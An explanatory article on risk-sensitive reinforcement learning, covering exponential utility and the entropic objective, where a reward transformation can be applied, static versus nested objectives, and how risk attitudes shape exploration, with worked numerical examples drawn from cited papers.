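# How risk-sensitive reward transformations affect learning in reinforcement learning agents

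## Rewards, utility functions and the entropic objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The standard agent maximises its average reward, regardless of how much the reward varies. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning applies a curved function to the reward before taking the average. If the function is concave, meaning that it flattens as reward grows, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size and the agent becomes cautious. A convex function, which steepens as reward grows, makes the agent more willing to take risks.

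A risk-sensitive reward transformation can change which behaviour ranks highest, and it also changes the values used in every learning update. If a cautious agent behaves differently from a risk-neutral one halfway through training, it may have a different goal, or it may be learning the same behaviour in a different way. More training can remove the difference only if the agents have the same goal.

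### The learning problem

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, picks an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule, usually random, for picking actions. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* R is the total reward of that episode. This total is often discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. R is random because of chance in both the policy and the environment, and the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return E[R].

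*Policy gradient* methods run the current policy and then raise the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a weight computed from the return. In the simplest version, which Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, take as their starting point, the policy's parameters move by

α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the step size, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the action likelier. The quantity b is a *baseline*. It may depend on the state but not on the action, and it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions must sum to one and an equal push on each of them cancels out.

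*Temporal-difference learning* estimates the return V(s) expected from each state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent computes the prediction error r + γV(s′) − V(s) and adds a fraction of it to V(s). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the complete return before updating. Many systems combine value learning with policy gradients by using a learned value estimate to weight the gradient.

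### A gamble in numbers

A *utility function* U is an increasing function applied to the return R. An agent with this utility maximises E[U(R)] instead of E[R]. Utilities have no natural unit, so it helps to convert them back into reward. The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble, U⁻¹(E[U(R)]), is the guaranteed amount with the same expected utility. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the example of a choice between a certain 50 and a 5% chance of 1000. Both average 50, but most people take the certain 50, so their certainty equivalent for the lottery is below 50.

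The utility function that dominates the field is *exponential utility*, U(R) = exp(βR)/β, where the risk parameter β sets how strongly the function bends and in which direction. Its certainty equivalent is the *entropic objective*:

J(β) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

The entropic formula is undefined at β = 0, so by convention its value there is its limit, the average return E[R]. For a fair coin that gives a return of 0 or 2, this average is 1.

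| β | U(0) | U(2) | Average utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.135 | −0.568 | 0.566 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.389 | 4.195 | 1.434 |

If all three agents can choose between the coin flip and a sure 0.8, only the agent with β = −1 takes the sure amount.

When β is negative, exp(βR) falls as the return R rises, so the utility function divides by β to make utility increase with the return. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Expectation* that an implementation that works with rewards multiplied by a negative β, and doesn't convert them back, selects the smallest immediate reward.

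Exponential utility and the entropic objective rank policies identically because the second is an increasing function of the first. Noorani and colleagues drop the logarithm from the entropic objective because it would apply to an expectation over possible next states, and the usual sample-by-sample updates cannot estimate the logarithm of an expectation without bias.

### From the average to the extremes

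For small β the entropic objective has a simple reading. Expand the exponential as 1 + βR + β²R²/2, take the expectation, use log(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2, and divide by β. What remains is

J(β) ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R]

so a slightly cautious agent pays a penalty proportional to the variance of its return, and a slightly bold one collects a bonus. For the coin, whose variance is 1, the approximation gives 0.5 and 1.5 against true values of 0.566 and 1.434. Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the error by β² times the cube of the return's range, divided by 48. That comes to 0.167 here, against an actual error of 0.066.

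The approximation is of little use when |β| is large, because the exponential then makes one end of the distribution dominate. The certainty equivalent never decreases as β rises. It approaches the worst possible outcome as β goes to minus infinity and the best as β goes to plus infinity. For the coin, it is 0.069 at β = −10 and 1.931 at β = 10.

As β grows, the certainty equivalent approaches the best possible outcome, and the rarity of that outcome slows the approach only a little. If the best outcome r_max has probability p, then E[exp(βR)] ≥ p·exp(β·r_max), so for positive β the certainty equivalent is at most log(1/p)/β below r_max. When p is 0.001, a β of about 6.9 is enough to bring the certainty equivalent within one unit of r_max.

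Whether a given β is large depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward at a fixed β has the same effect on the ranking of policies as doubling β. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, list this as a drawback of the measure, along with the difficulty of choosing β. Jonnalagadda and colleagues suggest measuring the mean and variance of a neutral agent's return and setting β to ρ · |mean| / variance, with ρ between −1 and 1. In CliffWalking, a small grid world where the agent walks beside a cliff, a β of 0.01 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, so even a small β can mean a strong risk preference.

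### Why the exponential

The idea predates modern reinforcement learning. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) replaced the average reward in a Markov decision process with a certainty equivalent. A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper gave one procedure for problems of fixed length and another for problems that never end. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz report that the field regards this as its first work and takes the name "risk-sensitive" from it. Both procedures compute an optimal policy from known transition probabilities, and later work addressed how an agent might learn that policy from samples.

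To choose their utility function, Howard and Matheson assumed that if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. *Paper Note: Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024), a summary of their article, calls this the "delta property". The utility function must then be linear or exponential. The exponential qualifies because E[exp(β(R + c))] equals exp(βc) · E[exp(βR)], so taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives the original certainty equivalent plus c. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites a related uniqueness result by Müller, which shows that, apart from the plain average, only an exponential yields a certainty equivalent that meets the standard definition of a monetary risk measure.

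With a square-root utility, adding the same amount to every payment can change the agent's choice. The coin paying 0 or 2 has a certainty equivalent of 0.5, so the agent prefers a sure 0.8. If every payment increases by 10, the coin pays 10 or 12 and its certainty equivalent is about 10.98, so the agent prefers it to a sure 10.8. The preference reverses even though the risk is the same and only the agent's wealth has changed. With exponential utility and β = −1, the coin's certainty equivalent is 0.566 before the increase and 10.566 after, so the agent prefers the sure payment in both cases.

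In a task with many steps, the reward collected so far is a constant added to all future outcomes. With exponential utility and no discounting, this constant doesn't affect which action is best, so an agent can choose its next action without tracking what it has already earned, and a planner can work backwards from the end of the task one step at a time. According to Marthe and colleagues, no other non-linear transformation of the return permits this. Other risk measures, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes, usually need a policy that depends on accumulated reward. Discounting removes some of this simplicity, and static objectives, which apply the certainty equivalent once to the whole return, then differ from nested ones, which apply it again at every step.

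Papers differ on the sign of the risk parameter, so readers will need to check it when consulting the originals. From here on, a negative β means risk-averse and a positive β means risk-seeking, as in the work of Noorani, Marthe, Jonnalagadda and their colleagues. Howard and Matheson used the opposite sign, as did Nass, Belousov and Peters (2019) in *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also use the opposite sign, and they write the risk parameter as γ and the discount factor as β. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, follow actuarial usage in taking positive β as risk-averse, and remark on the "lack of consensus". Results quoted below from papers that use the opposite sign have been converted.

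### Best policy, limit and path

The opening question conflates three things. The *best policy* is the one the objective ranks highest, and it doesn't depend on how an agent is trained. The *limit* is the policy a particular algorithm converges to. The *path* is the sequence of policies the algorithm passes through on the way.

A cautious agent and a neutral one can easily have the same best policy. Marthe and colleagues prove that in a finite problem the best policy is piecewise constant in β, changing only at isolated breakpoints. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) apply exponential utility to the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. Once the agent knows the environment, the utility function acts only on the expected return there. Because the function is increasing, it doesn't change which policy is best, so cautious and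 neutral agents agree. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis note that behaviour during learning "could be very different".

Agents trained on the same objective can still settle on different policies. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a one-step problem with three actions that give fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy that strongly favoured the worst action. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, and compared two baselines, one 0.5 above and one 0.5 below the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate. At any given policy, the two give the same average update and the same variance. With the lower baseline, the policies settled quickly, and some of the fifteen runs settled on the action with reward 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached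 the best action, though sometimes more slowly.

The sign of the weight R − b explains the difference. A low baseline makes most weights positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries, while a high baseline makes more weights negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it has just done. The algorithm also matters. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the plain gradient method for such problems reaches the best policy at any constant learning rate, and *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that natural policy gradient is guaranteed to do so if its baseline is the value function.

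Exponential utility has the same problem. Each action in the three-action problem has a fixed reward, so the action with reward 1 is best for any β. With β = −1 and no baseline, exp(βR)/β gives the three actions weights of −0.37, −0.50 and −1, so every sampled action becomes less likely. Writing the utility function as (exp(βR) − 1)/β changes it only by a constant and ranks all policies the same way, but the weights become 0.63, 0.50 and 0, so no sampled action becomes less likely. If the results of Chung and colleagues carry over from plain rewards, an agent using the second form is more likely to settle early on a mediocre action, even though both agents have the same attitude to risk.

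An experiment by Noorani and colleagues gives less clear evidence for the same conclusion. They compared a risk-neutral agent with agents at β = −0.1 and β = 0.1 on Cart-Pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. After training, the three agents' scores did not differ significantly on average or in either tail, but both risk-sensitive agents had approached their final level sooner. Their policies may still have differed from the neutral agent's, since they coped better when the experimenters changed the length of the pole. Even so, risk aversion and risk seeking change the objective in opposite directions, so a preference for or against risk does not easily explain why both agents learned faster.

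## When a transformation changes which policy is best

The faster learning on Cart-Pole is evidence about learning only if the three agents were learning the same policy. That depends on the shape of the function and, at least as much, on where in the calculation it is applied. Researchers who use the term "risk-sensitive rewards" may apply the function in any of five places, and the resulting objectives differ even when the function is the same.

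| Where the function enters | What the trained agent maximises | Can the best policy change without randomness? | With randomness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step's reward | Average of u(r₀) + γu(r₁) + … | Yes | Yes |
| The whole return | Average of U(R) | No | Yes |
| The prediction error | The values at which transformed errors average zero | No | Yes |
| The recursive value equation | A certainty equivalent applied at every step | No | Yes |
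| The objective after averaging | f(E[R]) | No | No |

The table assumes that each function is increasing and that a function acting on prediction errors leaves an error of zero at zero.

### Transforming each reward

The easiest change to implement is to replace every reward r with u(r) and keep the learning algorithm unchanged. The agent then maximises the sum of the utilities of individual rewards, which generally differs from the utility of the total reward. Koenig and Simmons (1993) warned planners against this substitution in *Utility-Based Planning*.

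Suppose one two-step plan gives rewards of 4 and then 0, and another gives 1.5 at each step. The first has the higher return, 4 against 3. If the agent instead maximises the sum of the square roots of the rewards, the first plan scores √4 + √0 = 2 and the second √1.5 + √1.5 ≈ 2.45, so the agent prefers the plan with the lower return. Attitude to risk can't explain this reversal, because the rewards are certain. Applying a concave function to each reward makes the agent favour rewards spread evenly over time, while a convex function makes it favour rewards concentrated in fewer steps. For example, squaring each reward ranks (3, 0) above (2, 2), by 9 to 8.

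Exponential utility also reverses the order of the two plans when the agent adds it up step by step. With u(r) = 1 − exp(−r), which is exponential utility at β = −1 plus a constant, the plans score 0.98 and 1.55. To get the utility of the whole return, the agent has to multiply the per-step exponentials, because exp(β(r₁ + r₂)) equals exp(βr₁) · exp(βr₂). Negating the products gives −exp(−4) = −0.018 for the first plan and −exp(−3) = −0.050 for the second, which restores the right order.

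Adding a constant to the utility function doesn't change which policy is best when the function is applied to the whole return, but it can when the function is applied to each reward, because the constant is then added at every step. With u(r) = −exp(−r), an episode of one step with reward 1 scores −0.37 and an episode of two such steps scores −0.74, so the agent ends the episode early and gives up half the reward. With u(r) = 1 − exp(−r), which differs only by the constant 1, the scores are 0.63 and 1.26, so the agent continues.

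An agent trained on transformed step rewards also ignores whether losses arrive together. Suppose an episode has two rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The return has variance 0.5 if the rewards are independent and 1 if the second always repeats the first. The expected sum of step utilities is the same in both cases, but the entropic objective at β = −1 gives a certainty equivalent of 0.760 for independent rewards and 0.566 for repeated ones.

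Applying the function to the whole return avoids these faults, but the best action can then depend on past rewards and costs unless the function is linear or exponential. Koenig and Simmons give the example of an agent with utility −√cost, which is mildly risk-seeking, choosing between a sure cost of 0.48 and an even chance of 0.10 or 1.00. If the agent has already spent 0.10, the gamble has the higher expected utility (−0.748 against −0.762). If it has already spent 1.00, the sure cost has the higher expected utility (−1.217 against −1.232). An agent that summed the utilities of individual costs would gamble in both cases.

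A related mistake is to replace a random reward with its average for the given state and action before applying any function to it. Many programs and proofs use this average, which leaves the expected return unchanged. *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) shows that it changes the distribution of the return, and hence any risk-sensitive value computed from it. In the paper's inventory problem, a shop with empty shelves that orders two units earns −8, 0 or 8 depending on demand, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0, but the certainty equivalent at β = −0.1 is −1.56, which an agent cannot recover from the averaged reward. Ma and Yu add the most recent transition to the state, so that the state determines the reward.

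### Weighting the prediction error

Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the learning rule instead of the rewards. They used Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates the value of each action in each state, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. Their version multiplies positive prediction errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ, where κ is between −1 and 1. A positive κ gives negative errors more weight and so makes the agent more cautious, whereas a positive β makes it less cautious.

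The simplest case is an action that ends the episode and pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Let v be the current estimate and take κ = 0.8. A payment of 1 gives a positive error 1 − v, which the rule multiplies by 0.2. A payment of 0 gives a negative error −v, which it multiplies by 1.8. The average change in v, before the step size, is

0.9 · 0.2 · (1 − v) − 0.1 · 1.8 · v = 0.18 − 0.36v = 0.36 · (0.5 − v)

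The ordinary rule gives 0.9 − v, so κ has moved the target from 0.9 to 0.5 and cut the speed of approach to 0.36 of the usual rate. A learning curve alone is not enough to separate these two effects.

Suppose the agent starts from an estimate of 0 with a step size of 0.1, and another action is already known to give a reward of 0.4. A risk-neutral learner that keeps sampling the gamble will on average rate it above 0.4 after 6 tries, while the learner with κ = 0.8 needs 44. Both eventually prefer the gamble, but if the experiment stops after 20 tries, the learner with κ = 0.8 will look cautious only because its estimate is still converging.

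Caution can speed this rule up as well as slow it down. For a payment of 1 with probability p, the rule learns at 1 − κ(2p − 1) times the usual speed, so a cautious learner is slower than usual when the payment is likely (p > 0.5) and faster when it is unlikely. With κ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, it learns at 1.64 times the usual speed, and its estimate moves to a low target of 0.012.

Neuneier and Mihatsch noted that convergence gets worse as |κ| approaches 1 and that a larger step size remedies this "to some extent". They showed that each sweep of updates multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − α(1 − |κ|)(1 − γ), so at κ = 0.8 the guaranteed reduction is a fifth of the usual amount. In the example, dividing the step size by 0.36 restores the original speed, but a single payment of 0 then halves the estimate. Once the estimates settle around their targets, their standard deviation is about 0.07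 under the ordinary rule, 0.11 with κ = 0.8 at the same step size, and 0.20 with the larger step size.

Neuneier and Mihatsch's experiment on an artificial stock market clearly shows the target policy changing with κ. The price tended to rise, but a sudden fall became more likely the higher it went, and the agent chose between holding cash and holding the stock. At κ = 0.3 the trained agent became more reluctant to buy, at 0.8 it was also quicker to sell, and at 0.9 it invested in only five of the tabulated situations. The worst-case policy, the limit as κ goes to 1, never invested. They then simulated 10,000 runs from a risky starting point with the policies for κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The two cautious policies made fewer losses, and gains did not differ significantly among the three. Because these results compare finished policies, they are evidence of how κ changes the target policy but provide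 little evidence about learning speed.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised the idea to any suitable function u of the prediction error. If X is the sampled target r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, the estimate settles at the number m for which the average of u(X − m) is zero, or some other chosen constant. This rule differs from transforming rewards in two ways. First, in a problem without randomness, the prediction errors are zero at the solution whatever u is, so (4, 0) still beats (1.5, 1.5). Second, when u consists of two straight lines meeting at zero, as with κ, doubling all rewards doubles all values, so the meaning of κ, unlike that of β, doesn't depend on the units of reward.

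Choosing u(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β makes the estimate settle at the entropic certainty equivalent m of the target. The average update can then be written exactly. Since E[exp(βX)] equals exp(βm), an estimate v moves on average in proportion to

(exp(β(m − v)) − 1)/β

When the estimate v is close to m, this is nearly m − v, the same as for an ordinary learner with target m. Far from m, errors of equal size produce unequal updates. At β = −1, an estimate 3 units too low rises by 0.95 times the step size, while one 3 units too high falls by 19.1 times the step size. The ordinary rule would move each by 3 times the step size. A cautious learner therefore corrects pessimistic initial estimates slowly, and may overshoot the target by a wide margin in a single step if its initial estimates are optimistic.

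The same lopsidedness complicates the convergence proofs. Shen and colleagues prove that their version of Q-learning converges with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the step sizes shrink at the usual rate, and the slope of u stays between two positive bounds. The function for κ meets the last condition, with slopes of 0.2 and 1.8 in the example. An exponential doesn't, so they cut it off at the extremes. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes this condition when rewards are bounded, which allows entropic values.

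Other rules reach the entropic value only for some distributions. *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) weights each error δ by the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)), which rises from 0 to 1 as δ increases when β is positive and falls from 1 to 0 when β is negative. If the target is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the estimate settles at μ + βσ²/2, exactly the entropic value. For the coin that pays 0 or 2, at β = −1, it settles at about 0.445, while the entropic value is 0.566. Two agents with the same β but different learning rules may therefore differ somewhat in how cautious they are.

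Shen and colleagues also compared two of the five places directly, though in people. Thirty volunteers played 80 rounds of an investment game, with three linked decisions in each round. The researchers fitted three models to the choices: standard Q-learning, a version with a curved function on the reward, and a version with the same family of functions on the prediction error. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the reward version improved on standard Q-learning by 23 points and the prediction-error version by 500. The placement of the function therefore made a large difference to predicted behaviour within the same family of functions, though this doesn't show which placement is better for training a machine.

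### Static and nested objectives

A rule that acts on prediction errors applies its certainty equivalent afresh at every step, since V(s′) already contains the certainty equivalents of all later steps. Its objective is nested. A policy gradient that weights whole episodes by exp(βR) has a static objective. For entropic values without discounting the distinction disappears. Let R′ be the return from the next state onwards and V(s′) its certainty equivalent there, so that exp(βV(s′)) is the average of exp(βR′) given s′. Then

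E[exp(β(r + V(s′)))] = E[exp(βr) · exp(βR′)] = E[exp(βR)]

and the nested calculation returns the static answer.

Discounting breaks this equality. The return is now r + γR′, and exp(β(r + γR′)) equals exp(βr) · exp((βγ)R′). Seen from the next state, the agent's risk parameter is βγ, one step later it is βγ², and so on. A static objective therefore requires a risk level that fades over time, β_t = βγ^t. With γ = 0.99 it halves about every 69 steps. The nested objective of Jonnalagadda and colleagues keeps β fixed instead:

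U(s) = r + γ · (1/β) log E[exp(βU(s′))]

*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example. In an ordinary state, the agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or take a risk for a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of falling into a bad state, where the reward is −10 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, the bad state has a value of −100. A risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it takes the risk. A nested agent with β = −0.1 values the risky action at −47.59 and the safe one at 0, so it always plays safe.

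A static agent with β = −0.111 has the same risk level, −0.1, at the first transition, and it too begins by playing safe. As its risk level fades, it plays safe for 38 steps and then takes the risk at every later step. By then, falling into the bad state lowers the discounted return, measured from the start, by less than 2 units, and the agent's remaining caution no longer outweighs the risky action's higher average. The best action therefore differs between step 1 and step 39, even though the state is the same. If the agent were restarted at step 39 with its step count reset, it would play safe again.

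So the two objectives lead to different kinds of solution. Thoppe and colleagues report that the static objective always has a best policy that changes over time but becomes fixed after finitely many steps, but the number of steps usually depends on unknown features of the problem. Existing methods for a known environment use risk-neutral behaviour after a chosen cut-off and work out the earlier steps backwards from there. For the nested objective, Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove that applying the value equation once shrinks the distance between any two sets of value estimates by a factor of γ, whether β is positive or negative. Repeated application therefore converges to a single set of values, and a policy that does not depend on time is best.

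The gap between the nested and static values depends on β and γ. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the gap shrinks in proportion to |β| as β goes to zero. Thoppe and colleagues prove that, for a cautious agent, the nested value of a time-independent policy is never above its static value. In problems that reliably end and have non-negative rewards, the best attainable nested and static values differ by an amount of order 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. However, the best policy for the nested objective may not be the best for the static one, even among time-independent policies.

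Neuneier and Mihatsch wrote in 1998 that exponential utility had no model-free learning algorithm. The obstacle is again the logarithm of an average, this time inside the value equation. Thoppe and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid this problem for the nested objective. One keeps a running estimate of the average inside the logarithm and updates it faster than the values. The other learns the exponential of the value, which it can update from a single transition, and takes the logarithm at the end. Under standard conditions, both converge to the nested solution with probability one. An agent trained with either algorithm and one trained with a policy gradient weighted by exp(βR) may therefore learn different policies, even at the same β and γ and after any amount of training.

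With other risk measures, the problem can arise without discounting. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that makes the same choice twice. Each time, it can pay 5 or take a gamble that wins 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The agent aims to maximize CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes. At the second choice, taken alone, the gamble has a CVaR of −10 and paying has −5, so the agent pays. Given that it will pay at the second choice, gambling at the first gives a total CVaR of −15 and paying gives −10, so it pays both times and always gets a return of −10.

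Gambling both times would lose 20 with probability 0.01 and otherwise bring in at least 90. The worst 10% of episodes then average (0.01 · −20 + 0.09 · 90)/0.1 = 79. (Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, which is the sum before the division.) An agent that maximises CVaR afresh at every state gets a CVaR of −10 when 79 was available. Zhou and colleagues propose to learn values that depend on the whole history of the episode, which requires a much larger table or network.

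### When the best policy cannot change

For some combinations of function and problem, the best policy provably does not change. These cases are useful controls, because if agents trained with and without the transformation behave differently, the difference must come from how they learn. Unless stated otherwise, the function U below acts on the whole return.

Replacing the return R with aR + b, where a is positive, doesn't change which policy is best, because the average becomes a · E[R] + b. If the same function is applied to each reward instead, it adds b at every step. This doesn't affect the ranking of policies if all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse the ranking if the policy influences the length. In a policy gradient, a rescales the step size and b shifts the baseline.

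When the environment is deterministic and always starts in the same state, any increasing U leaves the best policy unchanged. No policy can have an average utility above U(R_max), where R_max is the highest attainable return, and a policy reaches that average only if it obtains R_max every time. The ranking of the other policies can still change. Consider again three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. A policy that picks the first action 75% of the time and the last 25% of the time has an average reward of 0.75, more than a policy that always picks the middle one. With U(R) = 1 − exp(−R), their average utilities are 0.474 and 0.503, so the order reverses. Policies are random for most of training, so a risk-averse agent can favour different intermediate policies on the way to the same best policy.

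The guarantee also fails if the agent has to keep acting randomly. Suppose a path along a ledge gives a return of 10 and a detour gives 7, but a forced random action makes the agent fall off the ledge one time in ten, for a return of −10. The ledge path's average return is 8, so a risk-neutral agent still chooses it. At β = −1, the ledge path's certainty equivalent is about −7.7, so a risk-averse agent takes the detour, even though the environment is deterministic.

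A stronger result holds when returns can take only two values, L and H, with H the larger. If p is the probability of H, the average utility is U(L) + p · (U(H) − U(L)), which rises with p for every increasing U. All agents therefore rank all policies by their chance of success, including the random policies they pass through in training. Koenig and Simmons make the same connection in planning, where an agent should maximise its probability of reaching a goal if it receives one reward for success, another for failure, and no penalties along the way.

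When returns take only two values, every U is linear on them, because a straight line passes through any two points. U can therefore change only the step size and baseline of a policy gradient. For returns of 0 and 1, exponential utility multiplies the gradient by 0.63 at β = −1 and by 1.72 at β = 1. If an experimenter corrects for that factor and uses a baseline that shifts and scales with the utilities, the cautious, neutral and bold agents make identical updates. This control fails when returns can take more than two values, as happens with a small penalty for each step, or with discounting if successes can come at different times.

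A fourth guarantee covers policies that *stochastically dominate* the rest. A policy is dominant if, for every threshold x, its chance of a return above x is at least as high as that of any other policy. Such a policy is best for every increasing U. When its outcomes and a rival's are each sorted from worst to best, the dominant policy has at least as high a return at every percentile, and hence at least as high a utility, so its average utility is at least as high. A policy that always obtains the largest possible return is a special case, so Cart-Pole can serve as a control when an agent can balance the pole until the time limit in every episode.

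The proofs for two-valued returns and for dominance fail if the function acts on prediction errors. Suppose κ = 0.8 and an agent receives 1 for success and 0 for failure, without discounting. It can take a single 40% chance or attempt two hurdles in succession, each with a 70% chance of success. The two hurdles succeed in 49% of episodes, so they dominate. But the learned value of a chance p of receiving 1 settles at 0.2p/(1.8 − 1.6p), which is 0.069 for the single chance and 0.206 for one hurdle. The value of two hurdles in a row is 0.206² = 0.042, so the agent chooses the single chance, which fails more often. A pass-or-fail task that is a clean control for a policy gradient therefore may not be one for a value learner with weighted errors.

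An increasing function f applied after averaging cannot change which policy is best on a single task, because the policy with the highest E[R] also has the highest f(E[R]). The same holds for E[U(R)]. However, f can change the size of the steps considerably, since the gradient of f(E[R]) is the gradient of E[R] times the slope of f. The logarithm in the entropic objective divides the gradient of exponential utility by E[exp(βR)]. At β = −1, this leaves the gradient unchanged for a policy whose return is always 0 and multiplies it by 148 for one whose return is always 5. When one model is trained on many prompts, averaging f over the prompts can change which policy is best, because improving performance on one prompt may worsen it on another.

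Where no such condition holds, a β close enough to zero may still leave the best policy unchanged. In a small problem, one can locate the breakpoints that Marthe and colleagues described, which are the values of β where the best policy changes. For the choice between a sure 0.8 and the coin that pays 0 or 2, the breakpoint is at about β = −0.41. Agents trained at β = −0.3 and β = 0 therefore have the same best policy, but comparing agents trained at β = −0.5 and β = 0 mixes a difference in learning with a difference in which policy is best.

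## Effects on exploration

Risk-averse and risk-seeking agents may explore differently even when they have the same best policy. Agents usually explore by acting partly at random, which makes their returns vary. An objective computed from returns does not distinguish this variation from variation caused by the environment, so a risk-averse objective penalises exploration and a risk-seeking one rewards it.

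### Exploration noise counted as risk

Suppose an agent has three actions with deterministic rewards of 0, 1 and 2. An exploratory policy that picks at random between the actions with rewards 0 and 2 has the same distribution of returns as the fair coin discussed earlier. Its certainty equivalent is 0.566 at β = −1 and 1.434 at β = 1, while always taking the middle action has a certainty equivalent of 1 for every β. The risk-averse agent (β = −1) therefore ranks always taking the middle action above the exploratory policy, and the risk-seeking agent (β = 1) does the opposite. Both agents rank always taking the action with reward 2 highest.

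In a one-step problem the variance of the return splits into two parts:

Var[R] = E[Var(R | a)] + Var(E[R | a])

The variance of the return has two parts. The first comes from randomness in the environment, averaged over actions. The second comes from the agent choosing among actions with different expected returns. For small β, the entropic objective multiplies both parts by β/2. The second part vanishes when the policy always chooses the same action, so a risk-averse agent can remove that part of its variance penalty by settling on one action, even a poor one.

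This applies to policy gradient methods and to other methods that evaluate a policy together with its noise. Q-learning is less affected because its target uses the value of the best next action, regardless of which action the agent takes next.

In *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search*, Nass, Belousov and Peters studied this effect on a one-dimensional problem. The agent draws a number θ from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and receives the reward −|θ|. It learns both μ and σ, so it controls its own exploration noise. For every value of the risk parameter β, the best policy is μ = 0 and σ = 0. They computed the gradient over a grid of μ and σ values and found that a risk-averse update always reduces the noise, whereas a risk-seeking update may increase it.

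The sizes are easy to work out for a single point. At μ = 3 and σ = 1, the gradients are:

| β | Gradient for the mean μ | Gradient for the noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0 | −1.00 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.97 | +0.89 |

All three agents move their mean towards zero at nearly the same rate, but the neutral agent barely changes its noise, the cautious agent (β = −1) reduces it and the bold agent (β = 1) increases it. These differences come from the shape of the utility as a function of θ. At β = −1 the utility is −exp(|θ|), which is concave, so spreading the samples out always lowers the average utility. At β = 1 it is exp(−|θ|), which has a sharp peak at zero but is convex on either side, so spreading the samples out raises the average unless the policy already samples near the peak often.

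For some values of the policy's mean and noise, the risk-seeking gradient points away from the optimum because the agent gains more from extra variance than it loses in average reward. The mean still moves towards zero, but the noise grows even though the best policy has none.

Nass, Belousov and Peters warn that a risk-averse agent may explore too little and converge prematurely, while an optimistic one may cover the search space better. Their map doesn't show this happening because the problem has a single peak, which a risk-averse agent still reaches by following the exact gradient. Premature convergence becomes a danger when there is a second, higher peak and the noise shrinks before the agent has sampled it.

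Nass and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to return a badminton shuttlecock, with 35 attempts per update, 150 updates and five repetitions. Learning curves for risk-averse agents looked noisier, but agents with β around −1 or −2 finished with a higher average reward than the least risk-averse ones. One possible explanation is that hitting a shuttlecock takes precision, so less exploration noise helps once the swing is roughly right. Nass and colleagues concluded that the mixing of exploration noise with the system's own variability was "a strong limiting factor" and called for ways to separate the two.

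### A hundred arms and one best policy

A cleaner test needs a problem with two reward peaks and no randomness in the rewards. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one as a small model of a difficulty in training language models. Their problem is a *bandit*, which has a single state where each action, called an arm, gives a reward and ends the episode. The best of its 100 arms gives a reward of 1.0, a separate lower peak gives 0.6, and the starting policy is sharply concentrated around the lower peak.

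Agents with 0 ≤ β < 4 rapidly converged to a reward of 0.6 and stayed there. Agents with β ≥ 4 escaped this plateau and converged to 1.0. Since the rewards are deterministic, the best policy is the same for every β, so different goals cannot explain the difference in reward.

The agents used a policy gradient in which the weight of arm a is

A(a) = (1/β) · (exp(βr(a)) / E[exp(βr)] − 1)

where the expectation runs over the current policy. The weights average zero for every β, and as β goes to zero they become the ordinary r(a) − E[r].

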